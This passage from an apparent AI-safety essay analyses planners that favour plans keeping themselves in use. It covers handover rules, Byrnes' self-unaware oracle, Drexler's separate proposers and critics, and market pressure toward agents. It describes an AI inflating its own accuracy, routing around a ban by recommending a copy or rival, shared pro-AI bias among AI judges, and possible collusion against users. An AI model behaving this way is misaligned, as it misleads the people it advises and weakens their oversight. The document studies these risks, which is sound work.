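
A plan to telephone the AI at each trench now scores only 0.614, because the crew would get no answer and would turn to the engineer. The contingency plan still scores 0.729 and ranks first. The system also has a reason to put everything useful in the table, since leaving out any set of symptoms lowers the score. The stricter kind of MONA overseer judged a step the same way, by assuming that the town would finish the job alone, but a council can apply the rule without retraining anything.

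If the AI's forecast of its own accuracy is right, the rule lowers the chance of success from 0.857 to 0.729. If the AI is right only 90 times in 100, the rule does not change the chance of success, and at 88 it raises it by nearly five percentage points. The council could also ask for both plans and compare their scores. The gap is the AI's own estimate of how much its continued help would add, and the council can weigh that against the drawbacks of depending on the AI.

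The rule works badly for jobs that nobody can write out in advance. Over the ten trenches it lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.35, and even 0.35 depends on the table covering whatever the crew finds. The rule would do more harm to a research programme. If the table contains a mistake, the rule also excludes the adviser that might have corrected it.

A plan can satisfy the rule and still use the AI heavily. It might have the AI spend six months before the handover writing a manual for every pipe in the town. It might also call for the council to buy a different AI.

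### An oracle with no idea of itself

The council could forbid the system from including itself in a plan. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) describes a more thorough approach, in which the system's model of the world contains no "me". The system learns by hiding parts of a large body of data, such as everything on the internet, and predicting what is missing. It may learn from the news that a laboratory in Mexico is running an AI on a certain supercomputer, but it never concludes that it is that AI.

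Because such a system doesn't know that it has users, people can't ask it for a plan. Instead, a program makes it search its model for the most likely scenario in which, say, somebody discovers a cure for cancer in the next ten years. The scenario might describe a scientist who combines two therapies, and people then try that combination. Byrnes argued that a system that doesn't know it exists can't deceive anyone or try to preserve itself.

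He then described how the system could recommend itself. Suppose the cure works, newspapers report it, and the system keeps reading the internet. When someone asks it for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the likeliest scenario might begin with "those scientists in Mexico" learning the treatment from their oracle. This is very close to Armstrong's effect, even though the system doesn't identify the oracle in the story as itself. Removing the idea of a self therefore doesn't remove the preference, because the preference only requires that a useful oracle exist.

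Byrnes worried instead that if the system believed the Mexican oracle manipulated people, it might predict a manipulative answer and so produce one. He thought such a mistaken belief extremely unlikely, but suggested asking for a cure found by a group with no access to any AI oracle. That request works like a handover rule that covers every oracle, and it would also exclude the consultations.

His question has another consequence, which he doesn't discuss. The most likely scenario in which a town repairs its mains depends on how many towns use a method as well as how often it works. Suppose 40 percent of towns use a table and 5 percent ask an AI at every trench. The table accounts for 0.40 × 0.729 = 0.29 of all outcomes and the AI for 0.05 × 0.857 = 0.04, so the system would describe a town that uses the table. If AI use rose to 40 percent and use of the table fell to 20 percent, the figures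 would be 0.34 for the AI and 0.15 for the table, and the system would describe a town that asks an AI, even though neither method had improved.

Readers doubted that anyone could build the system. One commenter agreed it would probably be safe but said nobody knew how to make it, and that two of the post's three examples could easily become self-aware. Another said that giving the system data free of its own influence should be enough, and might be more than necessary, but doubted that anyone could clean data so thoroughly. That commenter had worked at a company that removed personal details from advertising data to the legal standard, then found it could still narrow each record down to about three people. Byrnes replied that he wanted to keep the system from recording its own workings, not to clean the data. That makes the task a software security problem, but the system could still read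 about itself.

About two weeks later he replaced the proposal. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* he called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary" and suspected that it would make the system worse at modelling the world, because knowing how one came to believe something is helpful. He kept the restriction on questions, so that he would ask, for example, how someone might design a better solar cell if the world contained no artificial general intelligence. He also barred the system from asking follow-up questions or requesting more data, and left open whether a system this restricted would be powerful enough to be useful. In a later note at the top of the post, he says that he is no longer excited about this direction.

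### Copies, successors and rivals

If a rule bans the council from consulting one named AI, the next best plan may be to consult another company's. Suppose that one is right 94 times in 100. Asking it at each trench gives a 0.831 chance of success, compared with 0.729 for the table. The ban then lowers the town's chance of success by less than three percentage points and leaves the town just as dependent on a machine. Any adviser that is right more than 90 times in 100 would do better than the table, including next year's version of the banned system or a copy under another name.

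The system can find this gap without any hidden motive, because it searches for the best plan that the rule allows, and that plan is usually the one most like the plan the council has just forbidden. In Veedrac's story, the model likewise suggested a different model as soon as the user told it not to call itself.

The council could ban all AI, but it would then have to define AI. The acoustic leak detectors and the engineer's record-keeping software may each rely on machine learning. Banning only AI that chooses the repair would be narrower and easier to check. It would also rule out a small program that automates the contingency table, so the council would have to decide whether it objects to machines in general or to depending on an outside adviser.

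### Separate proposers and judges

Under the measures so far, one system both proposes the plans and judges them. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that advanced AI could instead be a large collection of services, each doing a limited task. Several systems could propose designs, others could criticise them, and people could compare the results, as engineers already do when they invite competing bids and send them to independent reviewers.

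Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) adapted the idea to language models. Different models propose plans, independent critics help people choose one, and other systems carry out the steps under fixed budgets and schedules. Generating many plans and discarding most of them is normal in this arrangement, and a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

A familiar objection is that very capable systems would conspire against their users. Drexler replied that a conspiracy is fragile if it needs many participants with different training and information and opposed tasks, since any one critic could expose it. He would also use systems that keep no memory from one problem to the next, so that none could reward another for earlier help.

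Having other models rate each plan should work well against a system that favours itself. Suppose three companies' models each propose a plan with themselves as the adviser, and each overrates its own accuracy. If the council ignores each model's rating of its own plan and uses the other two models' ratings, the exaggeration has no effect. A critic with access to the records might put the first model's accuracy at 0.88, and the contingency plan would then come first, as it should.

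The roles have to go to different systems, though. The 2023 post separates the roles but allows one sufficiently capable model to fill all of them. That may be acceptable for the post's wider purposes, but a model that overrates its own advice when proposing a plan may well do the same when judging one.

Separate judges are much less effective against a bias towards AI in general, because they can all share it. Each judge's error is partly its own and partly shared with the others. If the judges' own errors are typically 0.06, averaging nine judges reduces them to about 0.02. If all nine also add 0.07 to the score of any plan that uses an AI, the average still includes the full 0.07. Drexler's conditions make it hard for systems to coordinate, but models that learned the same bias from the same public writing don't need to coordinate.

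Evidence suggests that current models do share such habits. All 11 models in the study of pro-AI bias overestimated in the same direction, and a French company's model preferred GPT-4's product descriptions even more strongly than GPT-4 did. Neither study asked models to judge plans. Still, if a council hired three AI judges and they agreed, it should not treat their agreement as three independent opinions.

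One remedy that fits the design is to give one critic the job of finding a plan that does nearly as well with fewer consultations, and to score that critic on whether it finds one. The council's records would also help, because an average of past results does not reflect enthusiasm for AI.

Competition between proposers can also cause problems. Drexler pointed out that advice need not be manipulative if designers score it as if the client will accept it, which is the principle behind plan-quality scoring. But he warned that if developers measure success by demand, the most popular systems may be those whose advice is appealing rather than good. A market that rewards return visits could therefore favour plans that require them, even if no single system gains from being asked again.

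He also said that systems in such an economy can best avoid being scrapped by providing valuable services. He called this a tropism, a word for the way a plant grows towards light, to distinguish it from a will to survive. A planner that stays in use because its advice is good would be an example, and separating proposers from judges is not meant to prevent that.

### Would anyone buy the restricted version?

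All these rules make a planner either less useful or harder to use. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that customers will not accept that for long. The essay compares systems that only inform people with agents that act for them. It says that people using Google Maps want to arrive without having driven, rather than be given good directions. Human approval also limits speed. If people account for half the time a process takes, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed.

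The essay adds that agents will also be more intelligent, because feedback improves their own learning too. A system that can choose which data to collect, which examples to study and how long to think will learn more than one that must use what it is given. AlphaGo, for instance, first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

Gwern's economic argument is about agents, but it extends to advisers. A company that sells the council a planner under the handover rule offers a 0.729 chance of success, while a rival without the rule advertises 0.857. The council would choose the first company only if it cared about dependence or doubted the rival's figure. One commenter under *Tools want to become agents* asked how anyone could stop people making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

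By 2026 the market has moved a long way in the direction the essay predicted, since many assistants can now carry out the plans they write. People still ask for advice, though, and the essay allows that regulation and fear of very bad outcomes could slow the change. Current sales show that people value AI that stays involved. But we can't tell much from them about whether buyers would refuse a planner that handed over a good table, because few people have been offered one.

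Prices do little to limit consultation. Companies commonly charge either a flat monthly fee, so an extra question costs nothing, or a fee based on the amount of text and images processed. Sending a few photographs costs pence, whereas each consultation would have to cost about £4,300 before the contingency plan became the better choice for the £100,000 job. Under metered pricing, the seller also earns more when a plan needs more consultations. That could influence how a company trains its models, although a planner that only scores plans receives none of that revenue.

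Drexler gave a reason to expect people to keep making the important decisions. Speed matters in trading shares or guiding missiles, but a strategy takes months or years to work out, and an AI good enough to make an excellent decision can offer leaders excellent options instead. Even American nuclear strategy, which provides for a very fast response, was developed over decades of deliberation. This is a strong reply to the claim that competition will force people to hand over control, but a weaker one to Armstrong, because a mayor who asks the AI for options before every decision keeps it in constant use, even if she makes every decision herself.

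Buyers could still impose some of these rules without waiting for sellers to adopt them. A council can require in its tender that every bidder submit a plan that works without further access to the bidder's system, alongside whatever plan the bidder prefers. Since every bidder has to do this, no company loses business by offering such a plan.
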